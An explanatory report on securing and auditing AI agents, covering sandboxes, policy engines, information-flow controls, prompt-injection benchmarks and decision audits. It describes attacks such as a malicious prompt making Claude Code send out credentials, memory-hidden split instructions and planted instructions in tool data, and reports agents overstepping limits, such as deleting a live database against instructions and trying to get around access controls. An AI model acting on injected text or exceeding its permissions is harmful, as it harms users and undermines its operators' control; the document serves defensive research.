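Anthropic applies much of this reasoning to its own products. Its engineers say, "Rather than supervising what the agent does, we supervise what it's able to do". One reason is that people supervised agents poorly. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

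In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt included routine set-up steps, along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, the company's model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network traffic and file access would have stopped this, whatever the agent or the user intended.

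Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits if customers believe containment makes them safe to use. But its engineers also describe several failures of their own boundaries, and they keep model-level defences as a further layer.

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, gives the clearest recent statement of the principle in *From Alignment to Access Control* (September 2026). She classifies policies by how precisely they can be stated and how firmly they can be enforced. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement relies on a language model or another statistical system and can't guarantee success.

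Baracaldo mainly criticizes what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer writes a rule into the model's instructions and trusts the model to follow it. She cites a programming agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access control outside the model could have prevented that, because "this agent may not delete the database" is a precise rule. She thinks instructions are useful for guiding a model but shouldn't count as enforcement.

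Baracaldo's evidence covers ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran into harmless errors such as a missing file. She reports that 64.7% of the runs with simulated errors led to dangerous actions, including attempts to get around access controls. She also describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, and three protective systems that used language models to police other agents.

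The paper is a survey with recommendations, so it doesn't measure how much safer a company becomes by moving its rules into code. Baracaldo also doesn't argue that hard enforcement is enough. Code can enforce a ban on a list of words, but "prevent hateful speech" is too imprecise for code, and she accepts a statistical filter as the right tool for it. The refund agent's $100 limit belongs in code, but "refund customers whose goods arrived damaged" requires judging a customer's story. Baracaldo would still want soft enforcement for that second rule, along with other safeguards, but a certificate confined to the access boundary would not cover that rule.

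## How a deterministic boundary is built around a model

An access boundary usually consists of several layers of software, because no single program controls everything an agent can do. For example, an operating system can stop a process from opening a file but can't distinguish a $64 refund from a $5,000 one, and the code that checks refunds doesn't control which files the process opens.

### Isolating the process and its files

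The lowest layer limits what the agent's process can read, write and run. It matters most when the agent can run code the model wrote, because that code may attempt anything the machine permits. A refund agent that can only call "read order" and "issue refund" needs little isolation. If the shop also lets it run scripts to compare delivery records, those scripts need to run in an environment that cannot reach the payments database.

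In May 2026, Anthropic published an account of how it isolates three of its products. It chose a different design for each, based largely on how well the typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the model's code runs on the company's servers inside a container, a walled-off environment on a shared machine. The container's files last only for the session and nothing runs on the user's computer, so the user has nothing to supervise. The barrier mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' sessions apart. The drawback is that the agent can't work directly on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

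Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine and needs access to the files, the command line and the network. Anthropic first let it read freely but made it ask permission for anything else, reasoning that programmers can read a command and judge its risk. Users soon approved requests with little attention, so Anthropic added a sandbox built from features of macOS and Linux. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. Anthropic also released the sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect the boundary. But a process outside the sandbox still determines whether each command runs inside it, and a careless approval can let a command run unsandboxed.

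Claude Cowork does office work for people who may never have typed a command, so Anthropic didn't want the boundary to depend on their approval. The model's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The user chooses a folder to share, and the code can reach only that folder and a settings folder on the real computer. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component could make an exception to the boundary. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept the code execution inside. The security software that companies install on staff computers still can't inspect the virtual machine, and administrators have to collect its logs afterwards.

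Isolation can't separate useful changes from harmful ones. An agent with permission to write to a folder can ruin everything in it, though Cowork also offers read-only access and writing without deletion. For the refund agent, isolation keeps stray scripts away from the payments database but has no effect on refunds, because the agent issues them through a service it must be able to reach.

### Network traffic and credentials

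The next layer blocks outgoing network traffic to any destination that isn't on a permitted list. The shop's list might contain the order service, the refund service and the model provider. A script that had read customers' addresses then couldn't send them to an unknown website.

A simple destination filter checks where traffic is going but not what it contains or whose account it uses, so data can still leak through a permitted destination. It also can't stop a harmful request to a permitted service, since a $5,000 refund request goes to the same address as a $64 one.

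Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need separate treatment because any code that can read them can use them. Anthropic keeps a Cowork user's credentials on the real computer, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a token, a pass with narrower rights that lasts for one session, and the company can cancel it without affecting the user's login. This applies the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

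In the shop, the refund service would hold the key to the payment provider, and the agent would never receive it. When a customer signs in, the login system could issue a token that allows the agent to read that customer's orders and request refunds on them for 30 minutes. A fraudster who tricked the model into revealing the token could do only those things until it expired, whereas with the payment provider's key he could pay anyone.

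A token establishes whose session it is and which kinds of request it covers. It doesn't limit amounts or determine whether a tenth refund request in five minutes makes sense, so the code that examines individual tool calls has to check both.

### A policy engine at the tool call

A policy engine checks each proposed action against written rules and allows, denies or escalates it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a compact grammar for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when their arguments meet stated conditions. The engine applies rules that forbid before rules that allow, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the model can try something else.

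Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the call. The refund agent's policy also needs facts from the shop's records, so in plain pseudocode it might look like this:

```
when the agent requests issue_refund(order_id, amount):

  session = the current session, from the login system
  order   = the record for order_id, from the order database
  day     = today's total of refunds paid without approval
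  lock order and day until this request is finished

  1. session expired, or does not cover refunds        -> DENY
  2. order missing, or belongs to another customer     -> DENY
  3. amount <= 0, or order.refunded + amount
     is more than the customer paid                    -> DENY
  4. staff have approved exactly this refund           -> ALLOW
  5. order.refunded + amount > 100                     -> ESCALATE
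  6. day + amount > 150,000                            -> ESCALATE
  7. otherwise                                         -> ALLOW

  on ALLOW: pay to the original card, then update the totals

when the agent requests read_order(order_id):
  DENY if the session has expired or the order belongs
  to another customer; otherwise ALLOW

any other request                                      -> DENY
```

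The engine checks the numbered lines in order and stops at the first one that applies. The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The tool has no argument for a bank account, so an attacker can't redirect a payment. Line 3 rejects negative amounts because a "refund" of −$90 would lower the running total and allow a later payment above the limit.

Suppose a customer has signed in and the shop has already paid $38,200 in unapproved refunds that day. The agent makes three requests:

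| Check | Cracked kettle, $64 | Faulty coffee machine, $240 | Another customer's toaster, $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order belongs to this customer | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Within the price paid | Yes | Yes | Not reached |
| Staff approval on file | No | No | Not reached |
| Order total after refund | $64 | **$240, over the limit** | Not reached |
| Day's total after refund | $38,264 | Not reached | Not reached |
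| Verdict | Allow | Escalate | Deny |

The shop refunds the kettle at once. It holds the coffee machine refund until a staff member reviews the case. If they approve it, the agent can repeat the request and line 4 allows it. The toaster request came from an instruction a fraudster hid in a message. The amount was within both limits, so only the customer match stopped it.

The words "exactly this refund" in line 4 matter because, if staff approval only set a flag on the order, the agent could obtain approval for $110 and then request $240. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-step procedure that prevents this. A trusted component writes out the full request in a fixed form, including the recipient and the session, and uses a secret key to compute a short code from it. The policy engine approves that code. A separate program, the only one able to call the outside service, recomputes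 the code from the request it receives and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If anyone has changed the request since the approval, the codes won't match and the program won't make the call.

Writing rules by hand is practical for a shop agent with two tools, but a general assistant may need different rules for every task, so Shi and colleagues have a language model draft them. The model writes an initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates, and a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together) compares each one with the policy in force. If the current rule allows refunds up to $100, a proposal to lower the limit to $80 takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions. If the proposal raises the limit to $120, the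 solver finds a call that only the new rule would allow, such as a $110 refund, so the change needs approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Under this arrangement, code enforces the rules, but a model still writes many of them, which makes it hard for an assessor to know the agent's limits in advance. Progent addresses this with a layer of hand-written rules that the model can't override. If those rules forbid a call, the model can't allow it, so a certificate could describe that layer before the agent starts work.

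A policy engine of this kind has no effect on what the model writes. If the agent promises a customer $500, the engine has nothing to check until the agent tries to pay. Rules about arguments also don't reveal where an argument came from. An email address typed by a manager and one planted by an attacker look the same once they are in the "recipient" field.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

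Information-flow rules cover where data came from and where it may go. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, a system that enforces such rules by splitting the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to read a courier's damage report and email a summary to the warehouse. A privileged model reads the manager's request, but not the report, and writes a short program:

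```
report  = read_file("courier damage report")
summary = quarantined_model("summarise the damage", report)
send_email(to = "warehouse", body = summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads the report and returns a summary, but has no tools. If the courier has hidden an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it. The summary may be wrong, but no extra email goes out, because the program has no step that would send one. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's branches runs, but can't add a new one.

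Splitting the models doesn't protect the values the program passes around. If the manager had asked for a reply to be sent to the address in the report, an attacker could have planted a different address there and the program would have used it. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a short function written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, it might block customer data from being sent to an address that came from an outside document.

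CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That works when the user is a manager, but the refund agent's user is a customer, who may be committing fraud. The shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted data and have the privileged model plan without reading it, which would leave that model much less to decide.

CaMeL judges each call as it happens, and Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a diagram of every route it could take, then tests rules against all of them. One rule requires an agent handling security incidents to eventually close or escalate any open ticket. Schneider showed that a monitor watching a run step by step can't enforce a rule like that, but this checker can because it has the whole program before the run starts. If a route breaks the rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample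 and the model revises the program. The diagram may allow more repetitions of a loop than would really occur, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

SecureClaw restricts what the agent's model can read. When the agent opens an invoice, the trusted software keeps the original and gives the model a reference number and a summary with details such as the supplier, amount and due date. The model can plan with these and pass the number to other tools, but it can't use the number to read the full document. The model can read everything in the summary, so that information can still leak.

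These protections don't automatically carry over when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the planted text as part of those instructions and sent the email. The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing text from a tool.

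### Path policies

Under a path policy, whether an action is allowed depends on what the agent has already done, as in Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the breaches companies worry about can only be described this way.

They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

violation score = *π*(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state)

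The score for a proposed action runs from 0 (no violation) to 1 (certain violation) and depends on four inputs. The first is the agent's registered identity, including its purpose, its owner and a fingerprint of its configuration. The second is the path, which is the record of completed steps with their inputs and outputs. The third is the proposed action, which is the next call the agent would make. The fourth is the shared state, which holds facts about other agents.

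Ordinary access control is the special case in which a policy uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Most other useful policies are nearly as simple. One gives a score of 1 if the agent tries to use personal data and no earlier step in the path has classified such data. Another gives 1 if a high-risk agent tries to contact an outside party without earlier human approval. The engine rarely has to reread the whole path, because it can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps and the most sensitive data the agent has accessed.

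The shared state matters when agents' work overlaps. If the shop has one agent for refunds and another for goodwill payments, each might pay the same customer $100 for the same kettle. Each agent's own path would look fine, but a common ledger would show the problem if it is up to date when the second agent asks to make its payment.

Kaptein and colleagues require the policy function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score. Otherwise the same path could pass on one run and fail on another, and nobody could check the audit record. To check it, an auditor can rerun the same version of the policy on the recorded path, action and shared state, then compare the verdicts. A mismatch means that the record is wrong or that someone changed the rules.

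Auditors can repeat the engine's decisions, even though they can't count on repeating the agent's. If the repeated verdicts match the original ones, this shows that the engine applied its rule to the recorded facts, but not that the rule was sensible or that the log contains every action.

The scores are less solid than the yes-or-no rules. The paper combines several policies with the formula

combined score = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ)

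Three policies that each return a low score of 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, which might be enough to stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone. The formula would be right if the scores were true, independent probabilities. But nobody yet has the labelled records needed to calibrate the scores, and Kaptein and colleagues say current systems treat them as measures of severity. A certificate would be better supported by rules that return only 0 or 1.

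Kyvvu, the company where two of the paper's authors work, sells an engine of this kind for agents made with LangChain, LangGraph or Microsoft Copilot Studio. The agent submits each proposed step to the engine and waits for a decision. The paper warns that a check the agent can skip guarantees nothing, so an assessor would also have to confirm complete mediation, meaning that every step goes through the check. Kyvvu's shared ledger can lag slightly when many agents run at once, and may then miss a violation.

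### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with working tools for email, Slack, banking and travel. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The test plants the attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return, then measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. Agent Security Bench (ASB) runs similar tests on ten kinds of agent, using five attack templates.

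Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents to make MultiAgentDojo. They also measured the loss in completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists.

| Defence and test | Tested by | Model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
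| Progent, ASB | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| SecureClaw, AgentDojo | Ma and Schmid | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% completed |
| CaMeL on each agent, MultiAgentDojo | Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of five | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer completed, on AssetOpsBench |
| CaMeL extended across agents, MultiAgentDojo | Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of five | 12.9% → 0.0% | A further 3.2 points fewer, on AssetOpsBench |

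The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the models and tests differ. The developers of Progent, SecureClaw and the extended CaMeL evaluated their own systems, and one of the original CaMeL's developers co-wrote the CaMeL comparison.

Progent's remaining failures come mostly from the model-written rules. On ASB, the attackers' tools often had names and descriptions so similar to those of legitimate tools that the model allowed them. The researchers had also set the system to accept every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

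The performance loss from CaMeL depends heavily on the model, since the privileged model has to write a program for data it will never read. For the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss on AssetOpsBench was 13.4 points instead of 21.6. But GPT-5.5 had also resisted every MultiAgentDojo attack without CaMeL, so that test could not show any security benefit from adding it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model.

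CaMeL was also run without any rules on its data labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns with and without those rules. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the MiMo-v2.5 model. When the rules were on, the system blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer screen, and reports that its version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A rival system, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step.

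Low attack success rates on fixed tests are weak evidence of protection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such tests often greatly overstate protection against attackers who adapt, although Progent held up well in the paper's main comparison. The benchmarks are more useful for showing how much work the boundary keeps the agent from finishing.

### Rule engines and model judges

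A company could instead use a second language model to approve each action. This model can compare a customer's story with a photograph, which no rule about amounts can do, and the company doesn't have to write rules for every case in advance.

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule engine to check the plans that language models draft after a security incident. The researchers considered using a model as a judge instead, but argued that it would add another non-deterministic decision, making runs harder to compare and giving the auditor a second verdict to explain. They did not test a judge against their engine.

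One experiment tested the easier alternative of putting the rules in the model's instructions. Two models were given 200 real incidents from a financial company's security team. The relevant rules required approval before restoring a computer or cutting it off from the network. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 36% of its plans when they weren't in its prompt and in 87% when they were. For GPT-5.2, adding the rules lowered the rate from 54% to 47%.

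The rule engine then removed all 466 unapproved actions without removing any step that the company's own analysts had taken. However, 431 of the 466 were restorations, and the analysts' recorded plans contained none, so removing them couldn't have lowered the score. Two other rules, on mandatory steps and their order, were never triggered. The experiment is good evidence that prompts don't reliably enforce rules, but weaker evidence about whether a rule engine also removes useful actions.

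In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model acts as the judge, approving or blocking commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the judge blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. It recommends the mode as one layer inside a sandbox, never as a replacement for one.

The two methods can also work together. Kaptein and colleagues treat a judge's verdict as a step in the path, which a deterministic rule can require. The shop could have a second model assess each damage claim and have the policy engine refuse any refund without a recorded "yes". As with the "damaged" field, the engine could confirm only that the "yes" was recorded, not that it was correct.

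## The case for assuring individual decisions

Suppose a customer's kettle arrives cracked and the refund agent turns her down. She has lost $64, but the agent has stayed within its access boundary, because it is allowed to refuse refunds. A certificate for that boundary would still be accurate, but it wouldn't help her. People who want assurance of individual decisions start from cases like this. They argue that most of the harm an agent does to customers comes from decisions it had permission to make, so an assessor who looks only at permissions misses most of the harm.

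### Duties that attach to the decision

The argument is stronger where the law regulates the decision. Suppose a lender's agent reads applicants' loan applications and credit files, approves loans of up to $5,000 and refuses applicants it considers too risky. A policy engine stops it from lending more or opening anyone else's file, and an assessor has confirmed that the agent has no other way to do either. The agent then refuses an applicant.

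In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions. A boundary certificate would list the data the agent could have used, but it wouldn't explain why the agent refused a particular applicant. It could rule out some reasons, since an agent with no access to medical records can't have read the applicant's. But the lender still needs the actual reason, and the model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of it.

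Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers automated decisions about people. A boundary can help more here, because the policy engine can hold every loan refusal until a member of staff approves it. An assessor can verify that rule, but can't tell from it whether the member of staff gave the application any thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the programming agent and, partway through, saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approving commands in a test environment differs from deciding on loans, but a lender that relies on staff approval should measure how often its staff disagree with the agent.

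Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A lending agent has the same access boundary when it approves an applicant as when it refuses one, so the boundary can't explain a refusal. To explain it, the lender would need a record of that applicant's case.

The UK's Consumer Duty concerns the outcomes that financial firms' customers get. A lender's agent that refused every loan applicant would stay within all its limits but serve customers badly. To show that its agent serves customers well, the lender needs figures on how customers fared across many decisions.

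Proving that the boundary is sound would therefore not satisfy any of these four laws, though the proof could be part of the evidence under Article 22. Regulation B and Article 86 require an account of an individual case, and the Consumer Duty requires statistics.

### Assurance without repeatability

None of this requires the agent to act identically on every run. The shop could collect 400 past damage claims, have experienced staff agree on the right answer to each, and run the agent on all of them. If it gets a share *p* of *n* claims right, an approximate 95% interval for its true pass rate is

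*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

An agent that answers 380 of 400 test claims correctly has a pass rate of 95%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. This interval is valid even if the agent's answers vary from run to run, provided the test claims resemble those it will handle in use.

The shop could also run each claim five times. That gives 2,000 results but still only 400 claims, so using 2,000 in the formula would make the interval too narrow. Repeated runs are useful for finding claims that the agent decides inconsistently. If it pays a claim in three runs out of five, two customers with the same complaint could get different answers, so the shop might send claims like that to staff.

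Tests before launch should be followed by checks on real outcomes. Each month, staff could re-decide a random sample of claims without seeing what the agent did. The sample should include plenty of refusals, because a customer who was wrongly refused may give up. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a model approves the commands. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users and their tasks may explain some of the gap.

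Drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in how the agent behaves, shows up in simple counts. If the agent handles 20,000 claims a week and normally refuses 12% of them, chance alone will rarely move the weekly figure by more than half a point, so a jump to 14% means something has changed. The shop can rerun its 400 test claims to find out what. If those results have also moved, the agent has probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model. Otherwise, the more likely cause is a change in the customers.

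To reconstruct a disputed decision, the shop needs a log of the customer's message, the records the agent read, the version of the model and its instructions, every tool call with its arguments and result, and any staff approval. With that log, a reviewer can judge whether the refusal was reasonable on the facts the agent had, without running the case again.

Anthropic notes that if text planted by an attacker steers an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. If the log also keeps the text the tools returned, a reviewer has some chance of finding the attacker's instruction.

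### Training a model to find violations

Fixed scenarios cover only the situations their author thought of. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (*PROBE*, October 2026) trained a language model to act as a customer and look for conversations in which an agent breaks its company's rules.

The test used a simulated flight-booking service with eight tools and 20 policies. For example, the agent had to quote prices in US dollars, get confirmation before changing a booking, keep internal fare codes secret and respect a passenger limit. The auditor was a small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the agent it tested had 30 billion. The auditor saw only the conversation. Separate checking software read the full record, including tool calls, and scored each attempt.

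PROBE scores its auditor during training in a way that discourages it from repeating one easy trick. The auditor gets full credit the first time a policy is broken in a conversation, half the second time and none after that, with more credit for serious policies. It also earns credit for reaching less-used tools and for sounding like a real customer.

The researchers then ran 50 new scenarios and counted how many of the 20 policies each tester broke at least once. These are the figures with all violations scored by ordinary code:

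| Tester | Share of the 20 policies broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 5% |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 35% |
| The same model, given examples | 45% |
| PROBE's trained 4-billion-parameter model | 55% |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model playing a cooperative customer | 60% |

The fixed script matched PROBE's coverage only when an expert told it in advance what triggers each policy, which should worry anyone who relies on such a script. In the last row, though, a larger model that was only trying to complete its bookings broke one more policy than the auditor trained to find violations, which counts against PROBE.

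Some violations were invisible to the customer. In one conversation, the auditor asked for a flight without naming a departure airport. The agent correctly asked for it, but had also called the search tool without that required field. An assessor who read only the conversation would have passed the agent.

The agent may still violate a policy that PROBE didn't break. In the evaluation of the final trained auditors, the agent made 1,222 searches, seven bookings and no cancellations. One auditor kept asking for eight seats to test the passenger limit, but the agent never tried to book, so the limit never applied. An audit report would have to list such policies as untested.

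Mishra and colleagues also found that a language model can be unreliable at grading decisions. During training, a model judged four policies that seemed to need interpretation. Two of the paper's authors labeled 208 of those cases and agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched them only 39.6% of the time. It is hard to attribute such a large disagreement to the authors' bias. One auditor had learned to exploit the judge's errors. The judge's count of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 during training, and the code-based check confirmed none of them. A shop that lets a model grade its refund decisions should first compare the model's grades with its own staff's.

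The evidence comes from simulated services and one trained version of each auditor. Against an agent built on a different model, coverage fell to 40%. On a second benchmark of 10 policies, training raised the number of policies broken from two to only three.

### Checking old decisions against new rules

A policy engine can enforce a new rule only on future requests. If the shop or a court decides in January that the agent should never have refused claims just because they lacked a photograph, someone has to go back through last year's refusals.

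Having a model reread every full record for each new rule takes a lot of compute. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method that uses less. One model reads each record once and writes a short account of what the agent did, called a ledger. This model is not given the rules that will be checked later. When a new rule arrives, another model uses only the ledger to check whether the agent followed it.

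The researchers used 900 records from three benchmarks that simulate office tasks, airline and shop customer service, and telephone support. The rules fell into eight sets, some forbidding a single action, such as cancelling a reservation, and others combining facts, such as "no email to anyone the user didn't mention". The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the checker gives a higher suspicion score to a record that breaks the rule than to one that doesn't, where 0.5 is equal to guessing.

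On four of the eight sets, checking ledgers was significantly more accurate than having the same model reread the records. On the other four, the difference was not significant. For the combined-fact rules on office tasks, the ledger scored 0.777, compared with 0.706 for rereading by the same model and 0.713 for rereading by a model more than twice the size. Most of the ledger's gain over the same model's rereading came from the rule about emailing people the user hadn't mentioned. A short account probably helps because the model no longer has to find the recipients in pages of tool output.

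Checking eight rules on an office-task record took about 50,000 tokens or slightly fewer with a ledger, compared with 240,000 when rereading the record. Checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with the ledger, because the model had to write it first, but with two or more rules the ledger used fewer tokens overall.

An accuracy of 0.777 leaves many mistakes. With false alarms held to at most 10%, the ledger method caught 60% of the violations of those combined-fact rules. That may be enough to find a pattern in last year's refusals, but the shop wouldn't find every affected customer's case.

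The ledgers did worst where a customer's complaint might depend on the wording. Rereading the original records was clearly more accurate for two rules about what a message contained and whether the user had asked for the action. It also scored higher, 0.896 to 0.770, on records of agents operating a computer, where the evidence was in long files and command outputs. Some ledgers failed to record whether the agent or the user had taken an action. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise keeping the original records, because every later check will miss any fact the ledger leaves out. They didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the model writing the ledger.

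On rules about single actions, an ordinary script that listed each tool call with its arguments did better than the ledger wherever the logs recorded those arguments. On customer-service rules that combined several facts, the script was no better than guessing. A company can get assurance on single-action rules just by logging arguments properly.

### How often the model itself holds

The tests so far measure ordinary failures, but model developers also publish success rates for attacks. Anthropic reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Auto mode catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude Code oversteps its task and misses the other 17%.

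The 100 attempts were adaptive only in a loose sense, because the attacks didn't respond to what Opus 4.7 did. According to Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, the test covers 19 scenarios, and its attacks come from a pool that people had built up against many models. The testers picked attacks that had worked on several of those models. Anthropic also tested its earlier models with an automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios, and it has since replaced the original test. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's models had come so close to a perfect score on the old test that it no longer distinguished between them.

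| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of existing attacks, 19 scenarios | Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 6.0% within 100 |
| Trained attacker, 40 coding scenarios | Opus 4.7 | 2.3% | 60% of scenarios within 200 |
| Trained attacker, 40 coding scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 57.5% of scenarios within 200 |
| Trained attacker, 40 coding scenarios | Opus 5 | 0.6% | 32.5% of scenarios within 200 |
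| Newer pool of attacks, 28 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

These results are for models that use extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before they act. The rows for the trained attacker and the newer pool also exclude the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. With those safeguards, the trained attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 25% of scenarios, down from 60%.

Against the same model, one attacker succeeded 6% of the time within 100 attempts, while a trained attacker succeeded in 60% of scenarios within 200. Anthropic points out that the trained attacker had unusual advantages, since it practised on the test scenarios and nobody stopped it after repeated failures. A shop's risk could therefore be well below 60%, but neither figure was measured on the shop's agent, with its tools and customers.

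The 83% has a simpler weakness, which is its small sample. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it comes from 52 real cases, of which the system missed about nine, so a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the system identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), the system took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. The system misjudged what the user meant, and no rule about commands would have settled that either.

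Later figures are better but measure different things. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and probably easier to recognise than an agent's well-meant overreach. In another test, outside evaluators ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of the same attack aren't independent, however, and if each scenario counts as one test, no successes in 72 tests is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The evaluators had also developed the attacks against an older model.

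A company can reasonably use such rates to choose between models, to see whether a safeguard helps, or to estimate how many errors its staff will have to correct. For these uses, it needs comparable tests and evidence that they resemble its own work. Even then, a rate can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

### The reply from the boundary

Supporters of certifying the boundary answer that each of these rates was measured for a particular version of a model on a particular set of tests. Attacks from the existing pool succeeded within 100 attempts 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.0% for the older Opus 4.7. A shop that moved to the newer model while quoting the older figure would have understated its risk, even if its own code had not changed. The $150,000 daily cap on unapproved refunds would have held with either model and against any attack, provided nothing could bypass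 the enforcement point. Anthropic, which publishes the rates, accepts that defences in the model can never be fully effective.

This is a good answer to anyone who offers a low attack rate in place of a limit. It doesn't address the case of the customer with the cracked kettle, because refusing her broke no rule. The shop can reduce such refusals only by examining individual decisions, and it has to accept a rate of wrong refusals as the result.

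Testing decisions can also show where the boundary should have been tighter. In PROBE, ordinary code checked 16 of the 20 policies from the start. A company could run some of those checks before each action instead of after it, so a booking above the passenger limit never goes through. An assessor could then certify that limit as part of the boundary.

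## The case for fixing the workflow in advance

Certifying the boundary and assuring the decisions both leave the model free to choose what the agent does next. If that freedom is the problem, a company can have programmers set the steps in advance and use the model only for the parts that need language, such as working out what a customer is complaining about.

In April 2026 the legal blog Data Protection Report argued for fixing an agent's workflow in advance. It was replying to an AI security vendor, which had claimed that SOC 2 was insufficient for AI. The vendor had also said that an agent has no fixed set of behaviours, may call services outside any predefined workflow, and decides which tools to use as it runs. The blog might accept the point about SOC 2, but it treats the other three statements as signs of bad design. It argues that "AI agents in most settings should have established,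 fixed behaviors" and that ordinary code should define success and failure, set the workflow and control when each tool runs.

They argue that a company that hasn't defined failure has in effect permitted the system to misbehave, and that the system will do so silently. A model's responses are probabilistic, so a tool that runs whenever the model calls it will probably run at the wrong moment eventually. Unrestricted calls to other services also give an attacker more weaknesses to chain together. They see some value in catching errors afterwards, but compare relying on it to making crash investigation the main part of aviation safety.

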